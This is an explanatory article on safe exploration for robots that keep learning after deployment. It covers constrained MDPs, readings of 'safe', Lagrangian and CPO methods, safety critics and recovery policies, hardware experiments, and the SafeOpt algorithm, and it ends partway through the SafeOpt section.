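# Safe exploration for physical robots that keep learning after deployment

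## What does it mean for a robot to keep learning after it ships?

Safe exploration is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial and error while keeping the harm from its trials within a stated limit. The problem is most acute for robots, because their trials take place in the same rooms and aisles that people use. It rarely arose for most of the history of industrial robotics, because an engineer programmed an arm to do the same thing throughout its working life and a fence kept people away from it. Some robots now keep learning after a customer has bought them, often without a fence around them.

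### Policies, rewards and trials

A robot's *policy* is the learned function that turns what it senses into what it does. The current kind of policy for general-purpose robots is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which developers make by taking a large model that already handles images and text and training it further to output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) writes the policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings, and $A_t$ is a short sequence of future movements. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can tell from the weights how the robot will behave somewhere new, so people have to run it to find out. A newer line of work uses a general model to direct the robot instead of a special-purpose one. *One Policy for 100 Household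 Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated contest, in which 14 tasks were assigned to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Policies mostly come from imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce what they did. In reinforcement learning, the robot makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can be crude. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot 1 for an episode (one attempt at a task, from start to finish) that ends in success and 0 for any other, so a success that knocks over a bottle on the way gets the same reward as a clean one.

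Imitation is still the default way to fit a VLA to a particular robot, but Kadam and Parsa find that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale. One method they review, RECAP, combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections. It more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, and makers want robots to practise because of gains like these.

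Practice requires exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. This is dangerous because the agent does not yet understand the consequences of those actions. Common exploration methods occasionally pick an action at random or treat untried actions as promising, and neither approach includes a way to avoid harm.

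A robot often can't do all its exploring in simulation before anyone buys it. Liu's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes an air-hockey arm that scored on 86% of its shots in simulation but on 12% when the same policy ran on the physical machine. After 3,000 episodes of real practice, which took about 24 hours, it scored on 71%.

### Four ways to change after sale

Companies already advertise robots that keep learning after delivery. Stevens (2026) reports in *Data centers to factory floors* that Walden Robotics builds factory robots that learn continuously in deployment, and that its machines have worked full production shifts alongside people since May 2026. According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), workers teach Reimagine Robotics' robots by showing them a task, watching them try it and correcting them on the spot.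 But "learning on the job" can mean at least four things, which differ in how much opportunity there is to test the changed behaviour before the robot uses it near people.

In the most literal sense, the learning happens on the robot, which attempts something, scores the result and adjusts its own weights. KrASIA's *Agibot, Longcheer test adaptive robots* reports that in late 2025 the Chinese maker AgiBot put such a system on a pilot production line run with Longcheer Technology, where robots learned new tasks within minutes. The Robot Report describes the same pilot as AgiBot's first use of real-world reinforcement learning on an active line. Unless the builders insert a pause, testers have no chance to step in before a robot's behaviour changes.

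Fleet learning pools the experience of many robots, trains one shared policy on it and sends that policy back to all of them. Wang and colleagues used this method with 16 robots, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) scaled it to 96.

Robots can also learn through periodic updates, which the maker trains on its own computers and ships as new versions. This is probably still the most common method in commerce. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reported in July that Nomagic, a Warsaw firm, had put a VLA into paying customers' warehouses and roughly halved the rate at which its robots stalled and needed human help. An update leaves time for testing, but it can also replace nearly everything at once. Kadam and Parsa trace NVIDIA's GR00T line of robot models through four releases, N1 to N1.7, over which NVIDIA changed both the underlying vision-language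 model and the format in which the policy expresses movements.

Adaptation through memory or context differs from the other kinds of learning because the weights stay fixed. The robot keeps a record of what it did and how that turned out, and the policy takes this record as part of its input. *VLRLA* (2026) reports this working in simulation and on real robots, including on tasks absent from training. The approach is still experimental, and most VLAs cannot use it because they act only on the current observation. It also makes a robot harder to check, since comparing the policy file before and after would show no difference even though the robot now behaves differently. The EU's Machinery Regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it, so it is debatable whether the term covers this kind of adaptation.

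In 2026, maker updates are in ordinary commercial use, and learning on the robot has reached the production line, at least as a pilot. Fleet learning runs on physical fleets of up to about a hundred machines, and adaptation through context is a laboratory technique. A robot can combine these categories, for example by taking a quarterly update from its maker and keeping its own memory between updates.

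### A fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots

Suppose a logistics company runs 1,000 wheeled robots, each working 16 hours a day, in aisles they share with people who pick and pack goods. The robots ship with a cautious policy that slows them down whenever somebody is near. They could deliver more per shift if they learned to drive faster around people, and the most direct way to find out how much faster is acceptable is to try it. A fleet this large is plausible, since the logistics company GXO plans to bring up to 1,000 humanoid robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

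Together, the hypothetical robots log 16,000 robot-hours a day (one robot-hour is one robot operating for one hour), or about 5.8 million a year. At that rate, events that are rare for one robot happen regularly across the fleet. An accident that happens once per million robot-hours would occur about every two months in the fleet, compared with once every 171 years for a single robot, on average.

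Researchers write such a problem down as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ (where the robot is, how fast it is moving, where the people are), a set of actions $A$ (commands to the wheels), and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of ending up in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores each step, here by deliveries made. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

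$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The sum runs over the $H$ steps after the start of an episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later steps count for less.

Nothing in this formula mentions the people in the aisle. One could subtract points for near misses, but then enough extra deliveries would buy a near miss. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two accounts separate. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$, a number that scores harm at each step, and a budget $d$, the most of it that is allowed:

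$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that this separation also stops an agent from reaching a high score through harmful behaviour. That is true only for harms the cost function captures. If it registers collisions but not frightening somebody off a ladder, the budget does not protect against that fall.

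### Three readings of "safe"

A budget on expected cost is only one way to say that a robot is safe. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common formulations, and three of them mark out the main choices:

- Expected cost within a budget: $J_c(\pi) \le d$, as in the CMDP above.
- A small probability of any violation: $\Pr_\pi[\,s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le H\,] \le \xi$, where $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ is a list of forbidden states and $\xi$ a small number.
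- No violation at any step: $\Pr_\pi[\,c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\,] = 1$ for every $t$, where $\xi$ is now a ceiling on the cost of a single step.

These can differ greatly. Suppose two of the warehouse robots work in episodes of one 16-hour shift, with no discounting. The first scrapes a shelf in every episode, at a cost of 0.1. The second incurs no cost in 999 episodes out of 1,000 but hits a person in the other, at a cost of 100. The first robot's average cost per episode is 0.1, and the second's is 100 divided by 1,000, which is also 0.1. Both robots therefore satisfy a CMDP with a budget of 0.1, and if the second delivers slightly more, it ranks higher.

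If a violation is any step with a cost above 1, the scraper never commits one and passes on all three readings. The collider commits one in 0.1% of episodes. It passes if the limit on the probability is 1%, fails if the limit is 0.01%, and always fails the rule against any violation at any step. If any cost above zero counts as a violation, the scraper commits one in every episode and the collider still does so in only 0.1% of them, so the collider ranks as far safer on the probability reading. That reading ignores how severe each violation is, so its result depends almost entirely on the cost threshold chosen to define a violation.

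The risk of a collision also grows with the size of the fleet. If the chance of a collision is 0.1% per shift, a fleet that works 1,000 shifts a day will average one collision a day. If the shifts are independent, the chance of at least one collision on any given day is 63%.

If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of entering an unsafe state can never exceed that number, so limiting the expected number to 0.001 also limits the probability to 0.001. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the allowed probability, $\delta$, into the cost. In an episode of $T+1$ steps, an unsafe step costs $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and a safe step costs $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. Without discounting, these add up to the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps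 the probability of entering an unsafe state at or below $\delta$. However, limiting the probability does not limit the expected number of unsafe steps to the same value. If a robot enters a forbidden zone in one shift out of 2,000 and stays there for 100 steps, its violation probability per shift is 0.0005, which meets a limit of 0.001, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, which is fifty times that limit.

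Discounting is a harmless convention for rewards, but it also gives later harm less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 adds less than 1% as much to the sum as the same collision at step 0.

Many methods use the average largely because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the standard algorithms carry over almost unchanged. Wachi and colleagues call the probability version quite challenging to solve directly, and most work on it uses approximations or extra assumptions. The rule against any violation is used mainly where a single failure ends the project, as in planetary exploration and medical treatment.

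Safety limits also differ in when they have to hold. Liu distinguishes safe exploration, which respects the constraint throughout training, from safe policy learning, which only has to produce a safe policy by the end. Liu pairs the first with a constraint at every step and the second with a limit on expected cost, but other combinations are possible. Wendl and colleagues require expected cost to stay within budget in every episode of learning, so a robot may perform its task poorly for a while but must meet the safety limit throughout. This is stricter than requiring only a safe final policy, but the limit is still on an average, so a robot that sometimes collides with things can satisfy it every day.

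### When a trial cannot be undone

A program learning a video game can restart after a failed trial with only a few points lost, but a physical robot needs a person or another machine to reset its surroundings. Liu's air-hockey experiment needed a second robot arm, with a vacuum gripper, to return the puck between shots. Trials also run in real time, and each one wears gears and cables. Random exploration is a poor fit for such a machine. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that constraint violations on a robot often end in a major system failure. In the warehouse, the robot also works near people who have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

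The classical theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally summarizes this assumption as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." Physical systems often violate it. A crashed helicopter cannot resume flying, and a skier at the bottom of a valley with no lift cannot ski back up.

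In place of the assumption they put a requirement. An exploring policy $\pi_o$ sets out from a home state $s_0$, and at some moment $T$ somebody recalls the robot. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that brings the robot home with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\exists\, \pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_\beta\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\right] \ge \delta$$

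$B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the robot reaches home and 0 if not, $S_T$ is the state the robot is in when it is recalled, and $\beta$ is its belief about how the world works, including the transition probabilities $P$. A high $\delta$ is the cautious setting here. The order of the symbols matters because a single return policy has to do well across everything the robot believes possible. If the way back leads through one door in half of those possible worlds and through another door in the other half, a way back always exists, but a robot that cannot tell which world it is in may still pick the wrong door. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that no list of safe and unsafe states can replace the definition, because the same move can belong to a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on what the robot does next and how often it takes the risk.

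Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check, though this gives up some exploration. They tested it on a simulated rover crossing 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain, where the rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. When required to be 98% confident of return, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as the unconstrained rover, and at 70% about eleven times as much. At 100% it could not explore at all, because it could not be certain of returning across terrain it did not fully know.

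The careless rover lost out because the harm fell on the rover itself, but safety does not always benefit the robot in this way. A warehouse robot that hits a worker's ankle can still drive home and go on learning, so guaranteeing that it can return does not protect the worker. The robot needs a limit on harm as well as a way back. Turchetta and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, tested the two requirements separately on simulated Martian terrain and found that neither was enough alone. A rover that avoided unsafe steps but ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe path onward.

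Engineers often avoid these difficulties by hard-coding responses to known dangers, such as making a helicopter override its policy and climb when it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues agree that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, but they doubt it will keep working as systems become more autonomous and operate in messier settings. In a warehouse, which is fairly messy, a rule can slow the robot when its sensors detect a person, but it doesn't cover a person hidden behind a stack of boxes unless a designer anticipated that case.

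"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists six alternatives: changing the objective so that rare disasters weigh more, starting from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, staying within a region where even the worst action is recoverable, letting a trusted policy block any action it could not recover from, and asking a human. It notes that an agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for a human to judge. If each of the 1,000 warehouse robots tried one doubtful manoeuvre an hour over a 16-hour day, people would have to review 16,000 manoeuvres a day.

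## Can a limit on harm be built into the learning itself?

The most direct way to limit the harm a learning robot does is to put the limit into the training objective, as the CMDP does with its cost budget. The hard part is keeping to that budget while the robot is still learning.

### The Lagrangian method

The standard approach turns the constraint into a price. It multiplies the excess cost by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the reward:

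$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

An engineer could fix $\lambda$ by hand, but a good value is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed values on a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle wider than its permitted area. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot spent far too much time outside the permitted area, and with $\lambda = 5$, it never learned to earn any reward.

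Lagrangian methods, also known as primal-dual methods, therefore alternate between two steps. The first improves the policy at the current price, and the second adjusts the price according to the harm measured:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. The weight rises while cost is over budget and falls while cost is under budget, but it never goes below zero.

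Suppose a warehouse robot has a budget of 1 contact with a shelf per episode, the step size is 0.5 and the weight starts at 0. Over four rounds of training it averages 5, 4, 2.5 and 1.2 contacts per episode:

| Round | Contacts per episode | Excess over budget | Weight after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4.35 |

The method is working, since contacts fall every round, but the robot still exceeds its budget each time. This follows from the update rule, because a weight that starts at zero can rise only after the robot has exceeded its budget. The four excesses add up to 8.7, and half of that is the final weight of 4.35. In general, if the right weight is $\lambda^*$, the robot's total excess must reach at least $\lambda^*/\alpha$ before the weight reaches that value.

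The robot makes more contacts than the table shows, because each figure is an average over a batch of episodes. With ten episodes per round, the robot hits shelves 127 times when the budget allowed 40. The averages are also only estimates. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that measuring an expected cost exactly would take infinitely many episodes, so the true value behind a measured 1.2 could be above or below the budget.

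One could start with a high weight instead. Achiam and colleagues set it to 1,000 in their simplest tasks, which kept the robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its reward. They also doubt that a high starting weight is generally enough, because the weight comes down once costs are low, and the robot may then learn something new. In one of their runs, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its costs rose faster than the weight could adjust. This is worrying for robots that are meant to keep learning new skills after sale.

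### Overshoot and oscillation

After round four, the weight is at its highest even though the robot has almost met its budget. Further training will probably push contacts well below 1. The weight then gradually falls, the robot takes more risks, and contacts rise above the budget again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The usual update is an integral controller, which responds to accumulated error. They added a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the excess is changing. In the worked example, a proportional gain of 1 would make the weight 6 after the first round instead of 2. The extra terms damp the swings. In experiments reported with *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated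 test tasks, a version with these terms spent less time far above the limit than the plain method.

Damping reduces violations but still leaves many. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured the share of training that broke the limit, using four learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. The share was between 55% and 81% with the plain Lagrangian update, depending on the algorithm and task, and between 45% and 73% with Stooke's terms. Their own method, which also estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost, brought it to between 29% and 71%. It does this partly by starting with a loose budget, set at the robot's current cost, and tightening it gradually, so it allows some early violations by design. Even after convergence, policies trained with the new method on a simulated swimming robot broke the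 limit 12% to 14% of the time.

A violation in these benchmarks can be fairly minor. The Safety Gymnasium tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses count touching or displacing a hazard, leaving the safe region, and exceeding a speed limit. *CRAX* (2026) also counts rising above a set height and touching the ground with a restricted limb. The percentages therefore can't be read as injury rates. They show how often a learning method breaks a limit it was explicitly given, in a simulator that registers every breach. A physical robot that fails to sense a contact can't use it to update the weight.

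### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method discovers a bad update only after the robot has run it. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, tries to predict the cost of a new policy from data that the old one collected. For each recorded action it estimates the *cost advantage* $A_c$, which is how much more harm tends to follow from that action than from the old policy's average choice in the same state. A new policy that favours high-advantage actions gets a higher predicted cost. The update is

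$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c\big] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

where $A_r$ is the same quantity for reward. The last condition caps how much the new policy's choices may differ from the old one's. It is there because a very different policy would reach states that the old data do not cover, and the prediction would then be worthless. CPO calculates its penalty weight afresh at every update, so it does not have to wait for one to build up. If no permitted update fits the budget, it makes one that only reduces cost.

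Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far an update can exceed the budget:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With typical-looking values of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. So even if $\epsilon$ is only 0.01 contacts, the theorem allows 14 contacts above a budget of 1.

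In practice, CPO performs much better than its theorem guarantees. On simulated robots, including the four-legged one and a simple humanoid, it brought cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. Whether this amounts to safety during training is disputed. Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing near-satisfaction of the constraint at every iteration. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that budget-based methods guarantee safety only at convergence, and then only in probability. The theory contains an update that keeps every policy within budget if the first one is, but Achiam and colleagues did not use it because its steps would be impractically small. The more pessimistic description seems more accurate for the algorithms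 people actually run.

### Safety critics and learned recovery

CPO and the Lagrangian method both judge a whole policy by its average cost. A *safety critic* judges one action at a time. It is a learned function that estimates the chance of a failure if the robot takes a given action now and then carries on with its current policy. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

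$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is in a failure state and 0 if not. The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ determines how far ahead the critic can raise an alarm. If it is 0.8, a certain collision five steps away scores $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, and one six steps away scores 0.26. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the robot gets five steps' warning.

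Recovery RL uses the critic to switch between two policies. A task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. When the critic scores its proposed action above the threshold, a recovery policy trained to favour low-risk actions acts instead. A run-time shield also replaces actions, but here the critic and the recovery policy are learned and keep changing along with the task policy. When the recovery policy takes over, the algorithm records the outcome as though it had followed from the task policy's proposed action. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded, because it could not connect its proposals with their results.

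Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to use images from an overhead camera to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations, and Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. However, they did only three runs per method, and the ratio can rise with more successes even if the number of violations stays the same.

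Takeovers can also bias the learning. Many algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that the policy they are updating chose every action in the data. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows that recovery actions bias such updates, and that Recovery RL's relabelling, which suits the algorithm it was designed for, would cause this bias in PPO. Its correction gives the task policy credit or blame only for the steps it controlled, but still counts the reward from the whole episode. On three simulated walking robots, this led to 21 to 255 times fewer falls in training than plain PPO. Those figures assume that a working recovery controller already exists. On one of the robots, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall.

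### Google's legged robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is probably still the best-documented hardware test of the two-policy idea. The team, most of whom worked at Google, used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg. They replaced the learned safety critic with a set of warning states written by hand: the body too high or too low, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moving sideways or rolling too fast. When the robot entered any of these states, a recovery controller took over and steadied it.

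| Task on the physical robot | Learning time | Falls | Share of steps under recovery control | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 minutes | 0 | from 20% to almost 0% | 34% less energy |
| Catwalk (feet close together) | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at the first update | feet 40.9% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 minutes | 4 | from 82.5% to 67.5% | up to 4 jumps on two legs |

The fall count for two-leg balance comes from Google's summary, *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022); the paper reports fewer than five falls. The robot learned the first two tasks from scratch, but started the third with a policy trained in simulation, which produced two jumps according to the paper and one according to the summary.

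The team reports that the methods without a recovery policy could not complete even the ten episodes needed for a single update without falling. This is strong evidence against relying on a penalty alone for a robot that falls over easily.

The absence of falls in the first two tasks is encouraging, but it covers only 74 minutes. If falls occur independently at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4 per hour, at 95% confidence. The table also excludes the earlier period when the researchers tuned the warning states on the physical robot, using a policy that moved at random.

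The hardware runs also left out the method's look-ahead. In simulation, the robot used an approximate model of its motion to look ahead before handing control back to the learner. Extending the look-ahead from 0 to 20 steps cut falls on the catwalk task from 551 to 204, though the recovery policy acted nearly twice as often. The physical robot lacked the computing power for this, so its recovery controller ran for one second at a time instead.

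In the two-leg task, the recovery controller still had control for two-thirds of the steps at the end of training, so removing it would leave a policy that had hardly ever balanced unaided. Daneshmand and colleagues likewise assume that the recovery controller stays on after deployment. In systems like these, a separate controller provides much of the limit on harm, and the learned policy may never learn to limit harm without it.

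### Robot arms in 2026

Newer work starts from policies that already perform the task reasonably well, so the robot explores less wildly. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned such policies on a Franka arm in three tasks: pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, pushing around a moving obstacle, and playing a form of soccer inside a boundary. They counted failures that a person has to fix, such as a broken object or one knocked out of reach. Before fine-tuning, they trained a predictive model on demonstrations of both success and failure, and a recovery policy on demonstrations of escaping from trouble. During practice, the model simulates the next few steps, and the recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is too high.

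This reduced failures needing intervention by 73.1% and improved task performance by 11.3% on average. Li and colleagues also give a proof that the corrections speed up learning, but it assumes that safe actions bring more reward, on average, than risky ones. This is plausible when the risky action breaks the object the robot is trying to push. It is much less plausible where a limit matters most, such as for a warehouse robot that could make more deliveries by driving faster past people.

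Padalkar's (2026) dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (the same title as Liu's), narrows the robot's exploration. The robot starts with a policy learned from human demonstrations and experiments in each situation according to how much the demonstrations vary, within explicit limits on its state. Across physical and simulated tasks, robots using these methods spilled less liquid, collided less and pressed less hard on objects than those using standard reinforcement learning, and they needed fewer episodes.

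Magliano and colleagues address a side effect of such limits by modifying ATACOM, a safety layer that reshapes each action so that the robot slides along the boundary of its permitted region without crossing it. The original version weakens every movement at right angles to a nearby boundary, including movements away from it, so a robot that strays close tends to get stuck there. Their *directional constraints* calculate whether an action would bring the robot nearer to each boundary and ignore the boundaries it is moving away from. On simulated air hockey and drone tasks, this generally led to faster learning, with violations close to zero. Violations were sometimes slightly higher early in training, and the faster movements exposed small errors in the robot model. Earlier work used ATACOM to fine-tune a physical air-hockey robot, but the directional version has results only from simulation.

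All of these hardware results come from single robots in laboratories. They measure falls, spills, breakages and collisions with objects, but not harm to people.

### Does a critic have to see failures first?

The main objection to safety critics is that they learn to predict failures from examples of failure, which safe exploration is meant to avoid. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) supports the premise with evidence from a related kind of critic, one that judges how well a robot's attempt is going. Critics fine-tuned only on successful attempts were 26% less accurate at comparing a success with a failure, while those trained on both did well.

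One reply is to stage the failures in advance, under supervision. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected theirs by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. Pretraining on this data was critical to performance, while switching off later updates to the critic and recovery policy reduced it much less. In a simulated block-lifting task they normally supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough. The approach suits failures that do little harm, such as toppling a block a few hundred times, but nobody can collect examples of a robot running into a warehouse worker.

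Staged failures do no physical damage in simulation, and a simulation could include that worker. Yang and colleagues used simulated failures when they compared their method with Recovery RL on the physical catwalk task. They trained Recovery RL's critic on simulated data from a policy that sought out as many failures as possible. The critic prevented falls, but it was so conservative on the real robot that the recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of steps, against 6.8% with the handwritten warning states. A robot that spends that much time recovering learns very slowly. In simulation, the critic was too permissive, and the robot fell 603 times on the catwalk task, more than with any version of their method.

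Demonstrations avoid the problem by showing what is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) develops methods in which the robot keeps a set of states from which it has already completed the task. It may explore outside this set if it can probably get back, and each success enlarges the set. The robot doesn't need to fail, but the set starts small and grows only around what has already worked, whereas a critic trained on failures permits a much larger region. Demonstrations also leave the limit unstated. An expert who never drives down a certain aisle may be avoiding a hazard or may just have had no reason to go there. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trained simulated agents to infer the limit from expert behaviour. Their safety costs were 30% to 92% lower than those of an unconstrained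 agent, but still well above zero.

The objection is therefore weak for harms that are easy to reproduce and strong for serious injuries. It may also focus on the wrong component, the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery came too late or didn't work.

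For injuries, the practical option is to train the critic on a substitute, such as counting a failure whenever the warehouse robot passes within half a metre of a person at more than walking pace. These events are common enough to learn from and usually hurt nobody. However, someone has to choose the distance and speed, and the critic will have no examples of injuries the rule doesn't cover, such as a slow robot pinning a foot against a rack.

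## What must a robot know beforehand to explore with a guarantee?

A critic that learns from failures offers no protection until it has been trained on examples of them. Some researchers want a proof that, with high probability, every trial, including the first, stays within a stated limit. Such proofs exist, and researchers have run versions of the underlying algorithms on real drones and model cars. All of these proofs require the robot to have some knowledge before it starts exploring.

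### Why the first action needs prior knowledge

Suppose a robot can take action A or action B and has no information about either. In one possible world A injures someone and B is harmless, and in another the reverse is true. The robot has no data to distinguish the two worlds, so any rule for choosing between A and B does harm in one of them. Standing still guarantees safety only if the robot knows beforehand that stopping is harmless, and for a drone in the air it is not.

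Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call safe learning without any assumptions "clearly a hopeless task", since the learner wouldn't know where to start. Their proof assumes that at least one behaviour is already known to be safe. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, show that one such behaviour can be enough, although a larger set speeds up learning.

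Besides a starting point, the robot needs a way to relate behaviour it has tried to behaviour it hasn't. Without one, it can't learn anything about driving at 1.1 m/s from having driven at 1.0 m/s without trouble. It usually relies on a limit on how fast outcomes can change as behaviour changes, called a Lipschitz constant. Because measurements are noisy, the robot also needs calibrated uncertainty, meaning that when it gives a range for an unknown quantity, the true value lies in that range as often as it claims.

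### One measurement and a slope

Take one of the warehouse robots, and suppose engineers score each speed by a safety margin, which is the distance in metres between the robot and a test dummy once the robot has braked to a halt. Zero means contact. At 1.0 m/s they measure a margin of 0.6. If they know that the margin shrinks by at most 2 for every extra metre per second, then at a higher speed $v$ it is at least

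$$0.6 - 2\,(v - 1.0)$$

This stays at or above zero up to 1.3 m/s, so the robot can try any speed up to that limit, although it has only driven at 1.0 m/s.

If the true slope is 4, the margin falls to zero at 1.15 m/s. At the supposedly safe 1.3 m/s, the robot would need another 0.6 m to stop, so it would hit the dummy. The robot could not detect this mistake from its measurement at 1.0 m/s.

When the assumed limit is correct, the robot can repeat the step. Suppose the margin actually falls by 1 per m/s and reaches zero at 1.6 m/s. At 1.3 m/s the robot measures a margin of 0.3, which certifies speeds up to 1.45 m/s. Measuring again at 1.45 m/s certifies speeds up to 1.525 m/s, and further repeats approach 1.6 m/s in ever smaller steps. If the robot can only measure each margin to within 0.1, it has to subtract 0.1 from every measurement and stalls at about 1.5 m/s.

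It also can't jump over an unsafe gap. If the robot were unstable between 1.6 and 1.8 m/s but steady at 1.9, it would never discover that 1.9 was safe. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the best behaviour that a learner can reach in safe steps, which may be much worse than the best overall.

### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced, carries out this reasoning with noisy measurements. It models the unknown score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting $x$ a best estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near settings the robot has already tried. The range for each setting is $\mu(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma(x)$. Writing $\ell_t(x)$ for the lower end of that range after $t$ rounds, $L$ for the slope limit, $d(x,x')$ for the distance between two settings and $h$ for the safety threshold,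 the safe set is

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{\,x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\,\}$$

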